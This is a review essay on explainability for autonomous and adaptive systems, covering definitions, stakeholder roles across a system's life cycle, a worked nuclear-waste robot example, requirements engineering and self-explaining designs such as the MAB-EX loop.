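# Explainability for Autonomous and Adaptive Systems in Real Use: What Remains Unsolved

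## What does it mean for an autonomous or adaptive system to be explainable?

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour, settings or learned model while in use. Driverless cars and warehouse robots are autonomous, and software that adds servers when demand rises is adaptive. Many systems are both. An explanation tells a particular person, or another system, why the system behaved as it did. A system is explainable if its stakeholders, the people with a legitimate need to understand it, can get such an explanation.

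Researchers have been slow to agree on a more precise definition. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that only 56 defined explainability, even implicitly. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compared several definitions and proposed a common one, in which an explanation is information that contributes to somebody's understanding of some matter, in a particular context and for a particular goal. Whether information explains anything therefore depends on who receives it and what they want it for. In the paper's running example, a smart coffee machine fails to take Bob's order because it is still cleaning itself. Bob probably only needs to be told that, but a developer might want to know why the ordering screen stayed on.

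### A loan score and a ferry

Most explanation methods suit something like a loan model, which takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant (income, debts, past defaults) and returns one score. The same facts will produce the same score tomorrow. One can explain a refusal by varying the facts and watching how the result changes. This might show that the bank would have approved the same applicant with 2,000 euros less debt. That is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise.

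Beyer and colleagues are studying self-explanation for autonomous passenger ferries. Suppose such a ferry slows in mid-harbour, turns to starboard, passes behind a sailing boat and docks four minutes late. A passenger asks why it turned.

The ferry's turn makes sense only as part of a sequence, since the ferry had already slowed and still had a berth to reach. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts image classifiers, whose output depends only on the current input, with agents, whose past decisions influence their later ones. The turn also affects what the ferry will see next, because its cameras will face different water and the skipper of the sailing boat may react. Varying one input and holding the rest fixed works well enough for the loan, but for the ferry it can describe a situation that would never have arisen.

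One component of the ferry's system detects other vessels, another predicts their courses, another plans a route and another drives the thrusters. A bad route may therefore come from a wrong radar position rather than a fault in the planner. The system may also change over time. If an engineer widens the safe passing distance in June, an accurate account of how the ferry behaved in May becomes a misleading guide to how it will behave in July. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that learning and remote updates, which may come with little notice to the operator, leave people with outdated mental models of the system.

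### How such systems choose and change

Adaptive software usually follows a control loop that goes back to IBM's autonomic computing initiative of the early 2000s. According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), IBM was inspired by the nervous system that regulates the human body without conscious effort. The software *monitors* itself and its surroundings, *analyses* whether it is meeting its goals and what it could change, *plans* the best change and *executes* it. These four steps share a store of knowledge, so the loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K.

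*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers. The managed system does the job that users care about, and the managing system runs the loop and adjusts the managed system. On the ferry, the managed system steers. The managing system might detect fog, determine that the usual passing distance is no longer safe, and raise it from 30 metres to 50. Users can therefore ask two why-questions about the ferry, where they could ask only one about the loan model. "Why did the ferry turn?" concerns the managed system, while "Why does it keep so far away today?" concerns the managing system, and answering one may not answer the other.

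The steering itself may come from reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard set-up. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. A policy, often a neural network, is the rule that picks the action in each state. The total reward that the agent collects over time is the return. Many algorithms estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on from there. One of them, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

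*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. Suppose the estimate for slowing down is 60. The ferry slows, loses a point for the delay, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimate of 70. With γ at 0.9, the reward plus the discounted estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 70 = 62. With α at 0.5, the old estimate moves halfway from 60 to 62, to 61.

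After millions of such corrections, the policy may steer very well. But the number 61 summarizes many possible futures without recording the collisions or delays that produced it. If slowing scores 61 and holding course scores 58, the comparison determines which action the ferry takes, but a passenger can't learn anything about the sailing boat from it.

### What to explain, and when

Beyer and colleagues distinguish between explaining a model and explaining behaviour. Explaining a model, whether or not it involves AI, means setting out its capabilities and limitations. For the ferry, these might include the range at which it can detect a kayak and the weather in which it cannot. Explaining behaviour means accounting for what the system did in a particular situation, and they require this account to include the grounds, the cause and the steps that followed. An explanation with all three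 would be "A sailing boat was crossing ahead, and a vessel under power must give way to one under sail, so the ferry slowed and passed behind it."

By this standard, a ranking of input features does not count as an explanation, so Beyer and colleagues exclude LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known techniques, which score how much each input mattered and leave the reader to work out the rest. The exclusion looks right for a passenger but seems a little strict in general, because an engineer who knows the system may need only the ranking to see what went wrong. Under a definition like that of Leue and colleagues, the ranking would then count as an explanation.

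Saulières adds that an explanation can target a particular stretch of interaction between the agent and its surroundings, which is more than a single action but less than the whole policy. The passenger's question is about such a stretch, because slowing, turning and docking late form one episode, and explaining each action separately would not explain the whole episode.

Timing matters too. Beyer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation. *Real-time* explanations accompany the behaviour, *post-action* explanations come slightly later but still in time to be useful, and *forensic* explanations need long retrospective analysis. A screen on the ferry can show "slowing for sailing boat" as the ferry slows, and an announcement at the berth can explain the delay. After a collision, investigators may spend weeks on the logs. Leue and colleagues also allow for explanations before the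 event, as when a traffic system tells a passenger about roadworks before changing the route.

The National Academies make a different distinction. They call real-time information about what a system is doing "display transparency", and reserve "explainability" for accounts of its reasoning after the fact. Their committee thinks people under time pressure will decide mostly from the display, and that explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion. This is an expert judgement about military and similar work, but it also fits the ferry's bridge, where an operator with ten seconds to take over would have no use for a paragraph of explanation.

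### What explanations are for

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls explainability a central requirement because many kinds of people deal with these systems, including users, technicians, regulators, lawyers and investigators. These groups want different things from an explanation, and each goal needs its own test.

| Goal | What a successful explanation lets somebody do | How one would know |
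|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Find the fault behind a failure | Repair the stated cause, rerun the situation, and the failure disappears |
| Justified reliance | Rely on the system when it is right and step in when it is wrong | People make more of both correct choices with the explanation than without it |
| Contesting a decision | Show that a decision rested on a false or improper ground | Correct the disputed ground, and the decision changes as the explanation implied |
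| Assigning responsibility | Trace harm to a component, a person or an organisation | Independent investigators reach the same finding, and it fits the physical evidence |
| Certification | Judge the system against a stated requirement | An assessor can check the explanation against the system and get a pass or a fail |

Debugging offers the clearest test of an explanation, because the developer can usually run the system again. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) concerns failures in systems with black-box components, often from an outside supplier, and evaluates its method in two driving simulators. In the ordinary causal sense, a condition is necessary for a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. In a simulator, a developer can remove that condition and see whether the crash still happens.

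Measures of reliance can easily mislead. Explanations tend to raise trust, which designers often treat as the aim, but the National Academies cite experiments in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly reports that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive when the answer is wrong. A better measure counts both correct use and correct rejection of a system's advice. In an experiment by Mercado and others that the National Academies describe, showing operators an agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. If only correct use had risen, the operators might simply have been agreeing more often.

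The goals of contesting a decision and assigning responsibility are harder to test, because nobody can recreate the events in the harbour. The sailing boat has gone, and the ferry's software may have changed since. Both goals therefore depend on what the system recorded at the time.

For certification, Leue and colleagues end with a stricter definition than their first, requiring that an explanation consist of "provably correct" information and *measurably* contribute to understanding. Requiring a measurable contribution is reasonable for any of the goals in the table. Requiring provable correctness suits software that engineers build from explicit models, which is the case Leue and colleagues have in mind, though they concede that models of a system's surroundings always idealise. A steering policy inside a neural network usually has no provably correct description, so much of what people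 now offer as explanation of learned behaviour would not meet this definition.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Two qualities of an explanation matter for every goal in the table. Comprehensibility is how well the intended recipient can understand and use the explanation. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation describes what caused the behaviour.

Making an explanation more complete tends to make it harder to understand. Beyer and colleagues describe a complete explanation as a report of everything the system did, which few people could use. But an explanation can leave things out and still be faithful. For example, "It slowed because of the sailing boat" omits nearly everything but may still be true. An easy-to-follow explanation like this is a problem when the boat had nothing to do with the slowing.

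Ehsan and colleagues studied which explanations of an agent's moves people find convincing. They recorded 60 people explaining their moves aloud as they played the arcade game *Frogger*, then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these remarks to produce reasons for any move. One version of the network received only a seven-by-seven window around the frog as input, and the other received the whole board. When 65 new participants compared the results, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board reasons and 15 with the window reasons. But a reinforcement-learning agent could play the game well from a limited window, so people preferred reasons that mentioned things such an agent would not need. Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales do not necessarily reveal the true decision process. Because the moves in the study came from human players, the experiment could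 measure which rationales people preferred but not how accurately they described a machine's decisions.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether driving models plan better when they write out their reasoning before choosing a path. The training data contained about 50,000 samples from real driving, each with a written chain of reasoning. Human reviewers checked some 5,000 of these texts and sent back only two. Training the models without the reasoning made little difference to how well they planned, but removing information about the car's own state and navigation goal made their planning much worse. One model with neither camera images nor written reasoning planned as well as or better than a version with everything.

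This comparison shows that good planning did not need the reasoning. It does not quite prove that a model does not use the reasoning it has just written, so Song and colleagues also examined the models' attention during path generation and found that it was mostly on the state and navigation inputs. This is indirect evidence, but it also suggests that the reasoning had little influence on the path. A passenger who reads "slowing because the light ahead is red" would understand the explanation but might learn nothing about why the car slowed.

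Readers cannot detect this kind of failure by judging how sensible an explanation sounds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can have either without the other, and faithfulness comes in degrees. A useful check of faithfulness is one that an explanation can fail. For example, if a method produces the same output after the model's weights are randomised, the output does not reflect what the model learned. Even good checks are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models.

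### From fighter pilots to single predictions

The first systems in this field explained the behavior of agents. Medical programs of the 1970s such as MYCIN had justified a diagnosis by listing the rules they had applied, which gave readers too much detail about the program's workings and too little explanation of the diagnosis. Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) described Debrief, which let a simulated fighter pilot answer questions after a mission. To explain why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief recalled the situation and reran the pilot's decision program on it, removing one fact at a time. If the program then made a different choice, the missing fact had mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find which facts about it were.

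There is good reason to think such an explanation is faithful, because it comes from testing the same program that made the decision. The test requires a record of the situation and an unchanged copy of the program, and an adaptive system may not have either.

Ten years later, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) built a similar feature into a US Army training game. Trainees replaying a mission could click on any of their soldiers and ask the soldier questions about what the platoon was doing. Beyer and colleagues trace the term "explainable AI" to this work.

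As opaque machine-learning models spread, researchers came to use the term for a different problem, that of identifying which parts of an input had led to a given output. By 2019, Ehsan and colleagues could describe explainable AI as mainly concerned with non-sequential tasks such as classifying and captioning images. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, call this the data-driven branch and found comparatively little work on goal-driven agents and robots.

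Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn attention back to agents. They argued that explaining extended activity is far harder than explaining individual choices, and that an agent should have four abilities. It should explain why it preferred its plan to the alternatives, report what it did at whatever level of detail suits the listener, explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise. They knew of no system that could do all four. They suggested testing whether people, after talking to the agent, could predict what it would do in new situations.

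Reinforcement learning agents act in sequence, yet some of the more than 250 papers that Saulières reviews explain them with LIME or SHAP, which were originally used to explain classifiers. Scoring each input at one moment, as these methods do, would not answer the ferry passenger's question about a whole episode.

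## Who needs explanations at each stage of a system's life, and who gets them?

The ferry passenger is only one of the people who may need to know why the ferry turned. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. *Creators* own or build the system. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions informed by those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are affected by the decisions, *data-subjects* are people whose personal data was used to train the system, and *examiners* audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject.

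Creators want to improve the system, executors want to make good decisions, and decision-subjects may want to challenge a decision or get a better one next time. Data-subjects usually don't see the system's outputs, so Tomsett and colleagues think only openness about its data and inner workings can help them.

In most of Tomsett and colleagues' examples, the executor is a person, such as a judge who reads a risk score before granting bail. But it can also be a machine, such as the host website in their web-advertising example. An autonomous ferry likewise carries out its own decision to turn, but people still have to decide what happens next, such as whether to take over. They therefore need an explanation during or after the action, whereas the judge needs one beforehand.

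Roles are also only a rough guide to what a person needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based schemes treat roles as fixed and confuse what people know with what they need. These schemes tend to reserve detail about single decisions for creators, although an auditor who knows much less about machine learning may want the same detail. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied people in industry who build models, try to break them or use their results, and found that their tasks depended on whether the model was being conceived, built or deployed. Predicting what someone will ask therefore requires knowing the model's stage as well as the person's role.

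### From requirements to retirement

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a wheeled robot that patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste. It measures radiation at set points to check that the steel drums are intact, keeps a given distance from them, and avoids high-radiation areas where it can. The robot is a worked example for a design that they had not yet implemented. Over its whole life, such a robot would face questions like these:

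| Stage | Who asks | What they ask | What they do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Site managers (executors), future operators, the regulator (examiner) | What will the robot be able to tell us when it stops? | Decide which explanations to demand |
| Design | Engineers (creators) | Which component makes each decision, and what must it record? | Choose a design that can supply the answers |
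| Testing | Engineers and testers (creators) | Why did this run fail? | Repair the fault and run the test again |
| Approval | Safety assessor and regulator (examiners) | Which rules will the robot keep, and what is the evidence? | Permit, restrict or refuse its use |
| Operation | Operator, shift manager (executor), workers nearby (decision-subjects) | Why did it stop, and is the room safe? | Measure again, change the route or close the room |
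| Update | Operators, engineers, examiners | What will it do differently from yesterday? | Retrain staff, and judge whether the approval still holds |
| Retirement | Site owner, examiners, workers who appear in its training data (data-subjects) | Which records must we keep, and which can we delete? | Archive or erase the logs, data and software |

Choices made at the early stages in the table limit which questions can be answered at the later ones. If nobody asks early on what the robot should report after a refusal, the engineers may not record the detector readings, and no explanation method can recover them later. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a dataset of questions people would ask robots, partly so that developers know what to log.

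Testers need explanations from the physical machine as well as the simulator. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a case in which a robotic arm for catching space debris had 20 written requirements. Some of the requirements looked satisfactory in simulation until trials on a physical testbed exposed the hardware's limits.

Updates to a system cause problems especially for examiners. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner who tests what-if cases after an event needs the system to respond as it would have at the time. They think this could take a lot of resources for a reinforcement-learning system that keeps updating itself.

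When a system is retired, an accident investigator may want the site to keep everything, while a worker who appears in the training video may want the recording deleted. Deleting it might not have the effect the worker expects. A neural network behaves as before until somebody retrains it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model changes at once because it compares each new case with stored examples. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that data-subjects may want to know this before they ask for deletion.

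Some people have a stake in an explanation but never ask for one. Leue and colleagues call the people who receive an explanation its addressees and treat them as a subset of the stakeholders. A family living near the waste store has good reason to care whether the robot misses a leaking drum, but will probably depend on the regulator to look into it.

### One refusal, four explanations

In a hypothetical example, the robot stops at the door of Room 4 and does not enter. Its rules bar it from any area where the radiation dose exceeds 2 millisieverts an hour. It carries two detectors, and the software uses the higher reading. Detector A reads 2.6 and detector B reads 0.4. Detector A has been reading high since the robot hit a door frame that morning, so either the room is dangerous or the detector is broken.

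The operator has to decide quickly what the robot should do next and whether people should stay away:

> The robot has stopped at Room 4, where the radiation reading is 2.6 mSv/h, above the limit of 2.0. The two detectors give different readings, so this one may be wrong. People should stay out until someone has checked. You can measure again or send the robot on to Room 5.

The developer wants to find the fault and repair it:

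> At 10:42:07 the plan "enter Room 4" failed the condition "dose rate at most 2.0". Detector A read 2.6 and detector B read 0.4, and the software used the higher value. Since an impact at 09:15, A's readings have been at least five times B's. In a rerun using only B's reading, the robot enters the room.

The safety assessor wants to know whether the argument for the robot's safety still holds:

The robot must not enter an area above 2.0 mSv/h. It refuses to enter if either detector reads above the limit, so a detector that reads too high causes needless refusals but no unsafe entry. In 5,000 simulated approaches with one faulty detector, the robot never entered a room above the limit. The tests did not cover cases where both detectors read too low.

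The regulator wants to know whether the site has the hazard under control:

> On 3 March the robot refused to enter Room 4, as its approved rules require. Site staff do not yet know whether radiation has risen or a detector has failed. They have closed the room and will survey it by hand tomorrow. The drums inside were last inspected on 20 February, so the weekly inspection is overdue. The robot is running the software version that the site assessed in January.

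None of these texts would work for all four readers. The operator's version omits the impact at 09:15, which is the developer's best clue. The developer's version includes the impact but not whether to keep people out, which the operator needs to know. The assessor is asking about thousands of situations that have not happened, and an account of one morning cannot answer that. The regulator needs facts that the robot does not have, such as the plan for a manual survey. Combining the four texts would leave the operator searching a full page while a colleague waits at the door.

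The four texts have to agree with each other, so they should come from the same record. Luckcuck and colleagues' design would help because it sends all of the robot's information through one central component, which stores it and can adjust an explanation's detail and format to the reader's role and the time available.

Their design also lets an inspector ask about things the robot has not done, such as why it can't go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The software then tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule blocks it. An assessor could work through a list of safety rules this way before the robot enters the store, although each answer covers only the situation the assessor thought to ask about.

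### Where these needs conflict

An operator in an emergency needs a short explanation, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that even on an ordinary day, too much information could delay a decision at a critical moment. But a shorter explanation may leave out something the operator needs. The sentence about the disagreeing detectors takes a second or two to read, and an engineer shortening the message might cut it first because it doesn't explain the refusal. Without it, the operator would have no reason to measure again.

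Openness about a system can conflict with trade secrecy and security. Tomsett and colleagues note that a company may restrict what outsiders see of its system to protect intellectual property, and that a lender may fear that applicants will game a model they understand too well. In the nuclear store, an intruder could use a public account of the robot's limits and detectors to keep it out of a room.

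Explanations can also leak personal data. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on explanations in building and running machine-learning systems (machine-learning operations, or MLOps), describes how an attacker can exploit counterfactual explanations. These often lie so close to a real person's record that they can reveal sensitive facts about that person. Masking the data gives some protection but makes certain explanations less stable and less accurate.

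Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role its own level of access. This works reasonably well for a regulator, who can read confidential material under a duty of secrecy. It works less well for decision-subjects, who would probably get the least access even though they may have the most reason to contest a decision.

The conflict between reassurance and accuracy is harder to see because both can be called trust. Luckcuck and colleagues want explanations to help workers and regulators trust the robot, and they cite research in which explanations made up for mildly undesirable behaviour. That could be welcome when the behaviour is harmless, but an explanation that makes people more forgiving of a robot might also stop them reporting a fault. The statement "The robot is working as designed" would be true of Room 4 and would calm the workers, but it would leave out the possibility that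 a detector is broken.

### Getting the requirements on paper

*Elicitation* is the engineering term for finding out what stakeholders need from a system. For explanations, Luckcuck and colleagues recommend identifying the types of stakeholder, for instance with Tomsett's roles, and then consulting a representative sample of each type. They had begun to do this for the nuclear industry by giving 16 stakeholders a set of scenarios and asking what they would want to know in each. Other researchers use short stories about ethical problems, because people asked directly may give the answer that makes them look good. Another approach is to involve future users in the design. In one such study, of a socially assistive robot, the participants accepted the robot more readily afterwards.

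Turning such answers into testable requirements has proved difficult. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) reviewed 126 studies in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* and listed explainability among the most common challenges, along with writing specifications and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users. They also note that data scientists now often set a system's high-level requirements, which can put data quality ahead of what stakeholders need.

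The most detailed study of the process is *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026), in which eight practitioners at Daimler Truck thought aloud while writing explanation requirements for a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. Three groups first gathered requirements, one through interviews, one through brainstorming and one through task analysis, which means looking for needs in the steps of a job. The researchers and participants merged the results into one document. New groups then turned it into specifications, and finally the participants checked it through walkthroughs, structured user feedback and a comparison with the regulations.

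Participants first had trouble with the word "explanation", which they understood differently depending on their background and job. While brainstorming, they drifted towards familiar properties such as performance and safety. The task analysts could not tell where in the workflow an explanation belonged. When the groups wrote specifications, their explanation requirements overlapped with others on transparency, fairness and accountability, and they were unsure how to make any of them measurable. Diagrams of how quality goals help or hinder each other showed the trade-offs, but participants found them hard to manage.

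By the final session, many discussions were about whether the requirements were clearly worded, when the aim was to judge whether an explanation would help a user. Legal duties came up only in the comparison with the regulations, as did the conflict between transparency and confidentiality. The group had no lawyer to help with either.

These are early findings from a small group of engineers and researchers at one company, but Habiba and colleagues give a plausible account of how the problems built up. In their account, participants disagreed about what an explanation was, so they wrote vague requirements and later had nothing definite to check.

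The nuclear robot shows what a definite requirement might look like. "The robot shall explain its refusals clearly to the operator" is useless to a tester, because no result would count as a failure. A testable version could have three parts:

- Within five seconds of a refusal, the screen names the rule that stopped the robot and the reading that triggered it.
- In a simulator, bringing that reading below the limit makes the robot enter the room.
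- In a trial, at least 18 of 20 trained operators choose the correct next step after reading the message.

These parts test speed, faithfulness and usefulness, but they involve enough work that teams might prefer the vague sentence. Someone has to build the simulator, recruit the operators and decide on the correct next step. Lowering only detector A's reading in the simulator could fail the test if B were also above the limit, so the team would have to decide how to treat refusals with two causes. The figure of 18 is arbitrary until someone has judged how much harm a wrong step could do. The team might have to repeat much of this work after an update.

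The team cannot look up the criteria either. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the provisions of the EU's AI Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

### What eighteen professionals wanted

Much of the writing on what stakeholders need is informed guesswork. To replace some of it with interview evidence, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and covered how the systems had been explained to them and what else they needed to know. The results were turned into a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers.

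Only about half of the participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some did not care how a system worked as long as it did the job. Others found the available explanations too shallow or too technical and looked for their own. They changed an input to see what happened, watched YouTube videos, or sat with a developer and asked questions. Eleven of the 18 participants said that they or other stakeholders sometimes needed to examine the technical details.

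Most comments concerned how a system worked in general, whereas most explanation research deals with why it made a particular decision. Participants asked more often about data than about algorithms, and wanted to know whether the training data matched the situation they faced. They also wanted to see edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system starts to fail. Trainers needed these to teach others how a system misleads people. One participant said, "Contractors promise us the world," and another complained that vendors did not want to discuss limitations.

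In the interviews, a person's role did not neatly determine which explanation they wanted. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. A safety assessor who used to write robot software might well ask for the developer's account of Room 4. The four texts above are therefore better read as answers to four questions that anyone might ask, whatever their role.

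Hoffman and colleagues' Playbook therefore lists the people stakeholders need to reach as well as the information they need. They suggest, for example, that a delivered system should include a way for users to send questions to its developers. For the operator outside Room 4, the phone number of an engineer who knows the detectors might be more useful than a longer message. Luckcuck and colleagues propose that inspectors be able to try out instructions, and this would also suit the participants who preferred to experiment.

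The researchers recruited a small sample through their own professional contacts, and every participant had a postgraduate degree. The interviews are good evidence that experienced professionals differ in what they want, but they cannot show what a ferry passenger or a warehouse worker would ask.

### Who receives explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of how organisations use explanation tools, based on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use these tools, and the rest described how their organisations had deployed or studied them. The systems were mostly models that make single predictions, such as for credit or content moderation, so the findings apply only indirectly to robots and vehicles.

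The engineers who had built the models were the main recipients of explanations, which they used to look for errors before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, five of which served machine-learning engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight served the people affected by the decisions.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often disagreed with human experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern from its data. This made them useful for finding faults but awkward to show to customers. Some methods were too slow to run while a user waited, and some risked exposing private data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for, and one research scientist said that explainability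 sometimes became a box to tick. None of the interviewees had deployed explanations of a whole model, though these are closer to what most of Hoffman and colleagues' participants later asked for.

According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), studies since 2023 show that practitioners make more use of explanation toolkits, such as IBM's AIX360. They also adapt the output of methods like SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders, whereas earlier teams used these methods without adapting them. This helps people inside or close to an organisation, but a clearer chart for a loan officer does not by itself give the applicant an explanation.

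Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations served end users least, but researchers have written a good deal about explanations for them. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* reviews 219 papers from 2020 to 2025. Its tables list 76 papers on explanations for end users of deployed systems, including doctors and machine operators as well as the public, and only 21 on training a model or auditing it before release. The published methods may not reach these users, though, and the review found that individual explanations with a way to challenge the decision remain rare.

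The same review found that researchers usually study each stage in isolation. If a pre-release audit showed that a model depends on a fragile feature, the monitoring team could watch that feature in operation, but the papers seldom describe a way to pass the finding on. Few systems store their explanations for later use. For the nuclear robot, a weakness the assessor noticed in the detector rule might never be covered in the operator's training.

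Tools for software engineers show a tilt towards developers much like the one in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. Le and Le, in *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, classified 59 papers on explainable AI in such tools by the stage of development they served:

| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 8 | 14% |
| Implementation and security | 23 | 39% |
| Testing and debugging | 15 | 25% |
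| Maintenance and operations | 13 | 22% |

Forty of the papers aimed their explanations at developers or testers. The remaining 19 were divided among the other roles, including architects, operators and compliance officers. Only eight papers specified what a particular role needed, and none fully tested whether its explanations were faithful. The tools in these papers help people write software and are not themselves robots or vehicles, but engineers may use them to build autonomous systems.

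Researchers also rarely check their explanations with the intended users. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, estimates that about 11% of explainability papers at machine-learning conferences include a user study, compared with closer to 20% at the computer-vision and language-processing conferences it examined.

Neither of the two reviews that sort papers by stage has a category for a system's retirement. Data-subjects also get little attention. The MLOps review lists a dozen or so papers on explanations and data privacy, but most are about preventing explanations from leaking personal information, rather than telling people how a system has used theirs. A site that retires its inspection robot would find little guidance in either review on which logs to keep, or on what to tell a worker who asks for a recording back.

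## How can a system be built to explain its own behaviour?

Engineers add most explanation tools to a system after building it, but they can instead plan for explanation from the start and include a component that produces it. Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behaviour while it runs, and they allow the explaining component to sit outside the system it explains. Leue and colleagues also allow this. In their example, a smart-home app, rather than the coffee machine, tells the user what went wrong.

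A component that explains a system's behaviour needs a model that links that behaviour to possible reasons. Designs differ mainly in what this model contains, who writes it and how closely it is tied to the running software.

### One stopped car

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) sets out in full the MAB-EX loop (monitor, analyse, build, explain). The loop came out of a seminar in January 2019, and several later designs build on it. It adapts the MAPE-K loop of self-adaptive software. Both loops begin by monitoring and analysing, but MAB-EX then builds and delivers an explanation, while MAPE-K plans and executes a change. MAB-EX can also explain systems that are not adaptive.

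In Blumreiter and colleagues' example, roadworks leave a narrow passage in a street. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells each one to enter or stop. One car has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear, and its driver wonders why.

| Step | Data it uses | Model or rule it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The car's lane, the controller's reply, any question from the driver | A choice of which signals to watch | A car on lane 1 has been refused entry |
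| Analyse | The monitored signals | A rule for what needs explaining, here any refusal on lane 1 | An explanation is due |
| Build | The refusal and the events before it | An explanation model linking events to the system's reactions | Two causes: an oncoming car and a registered emergency vehicle |
| Explain | The two causes | A recipient model of the reader's preferred format and level of detail | A sentence on the driver's display |

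The last two steps are separate because different readers may need the same information in different forms. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) also separate them in the seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*. Building the explanation is usually the hardest step, and Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways to do it. One is a tree with "vehicle stops" at its root and possible reasons on its branches. Each reason has a condition that the software can check and a sentence to display if the condition holds. Similar trees had already helped operators of autonomous underwater vehicles understand what the vehicles were doing and why. Engineers can add a tree to a finished system while changing little or nothing else in the system.

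But they have to write the tree by hand and foresee every event and reason. Suppose the controller later gets a fairness rule that lets cars from the other side go first if they have waited a long time, and nobody adds a branch for it. When only that rule stops a car, the system will have no explanation. When there is also an oncoming car in the passage, the system will mention only that car, and the driver will expect to move as soon as it passes.

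The other way uses executable scenarios, which are short rules about what must, may or must not follow an event, each with a comment giving its reason. When the car registers, three scenarios become active. One allows entry by default, one forbids it while a car is coming through, and one forbids it while a priority vehicle is registered. Both prohibitions apply, so the controller refuses entry, and the software joins the comments from the two prohibitions into a sentence. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the software searches past states for the event that made this true and finds the emergency vehicle's registration. Running the scenarios forwards could also show when the car will be allowed to enter, which the tree cannot do.

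The scenarios can also serve as the controller's own program. The explanation then comes from the same rules that produced the decision, which is a good reason to think it is faithful. But the comments are still free text, and a programmer could change a rule and forget to update its comment. If the scenarios exist only in the explanation component, they can become outdated when the controller changes, just as the tree can.

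MAB-EX includes a learning component for behaviour that its model does not cover. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather, an algorithm or a human expert can add the case to the model afterwards. The system can then explain the manoeuvre later or the next time it happens, but not when it first happens, which is when the passengers are most likely to ask.

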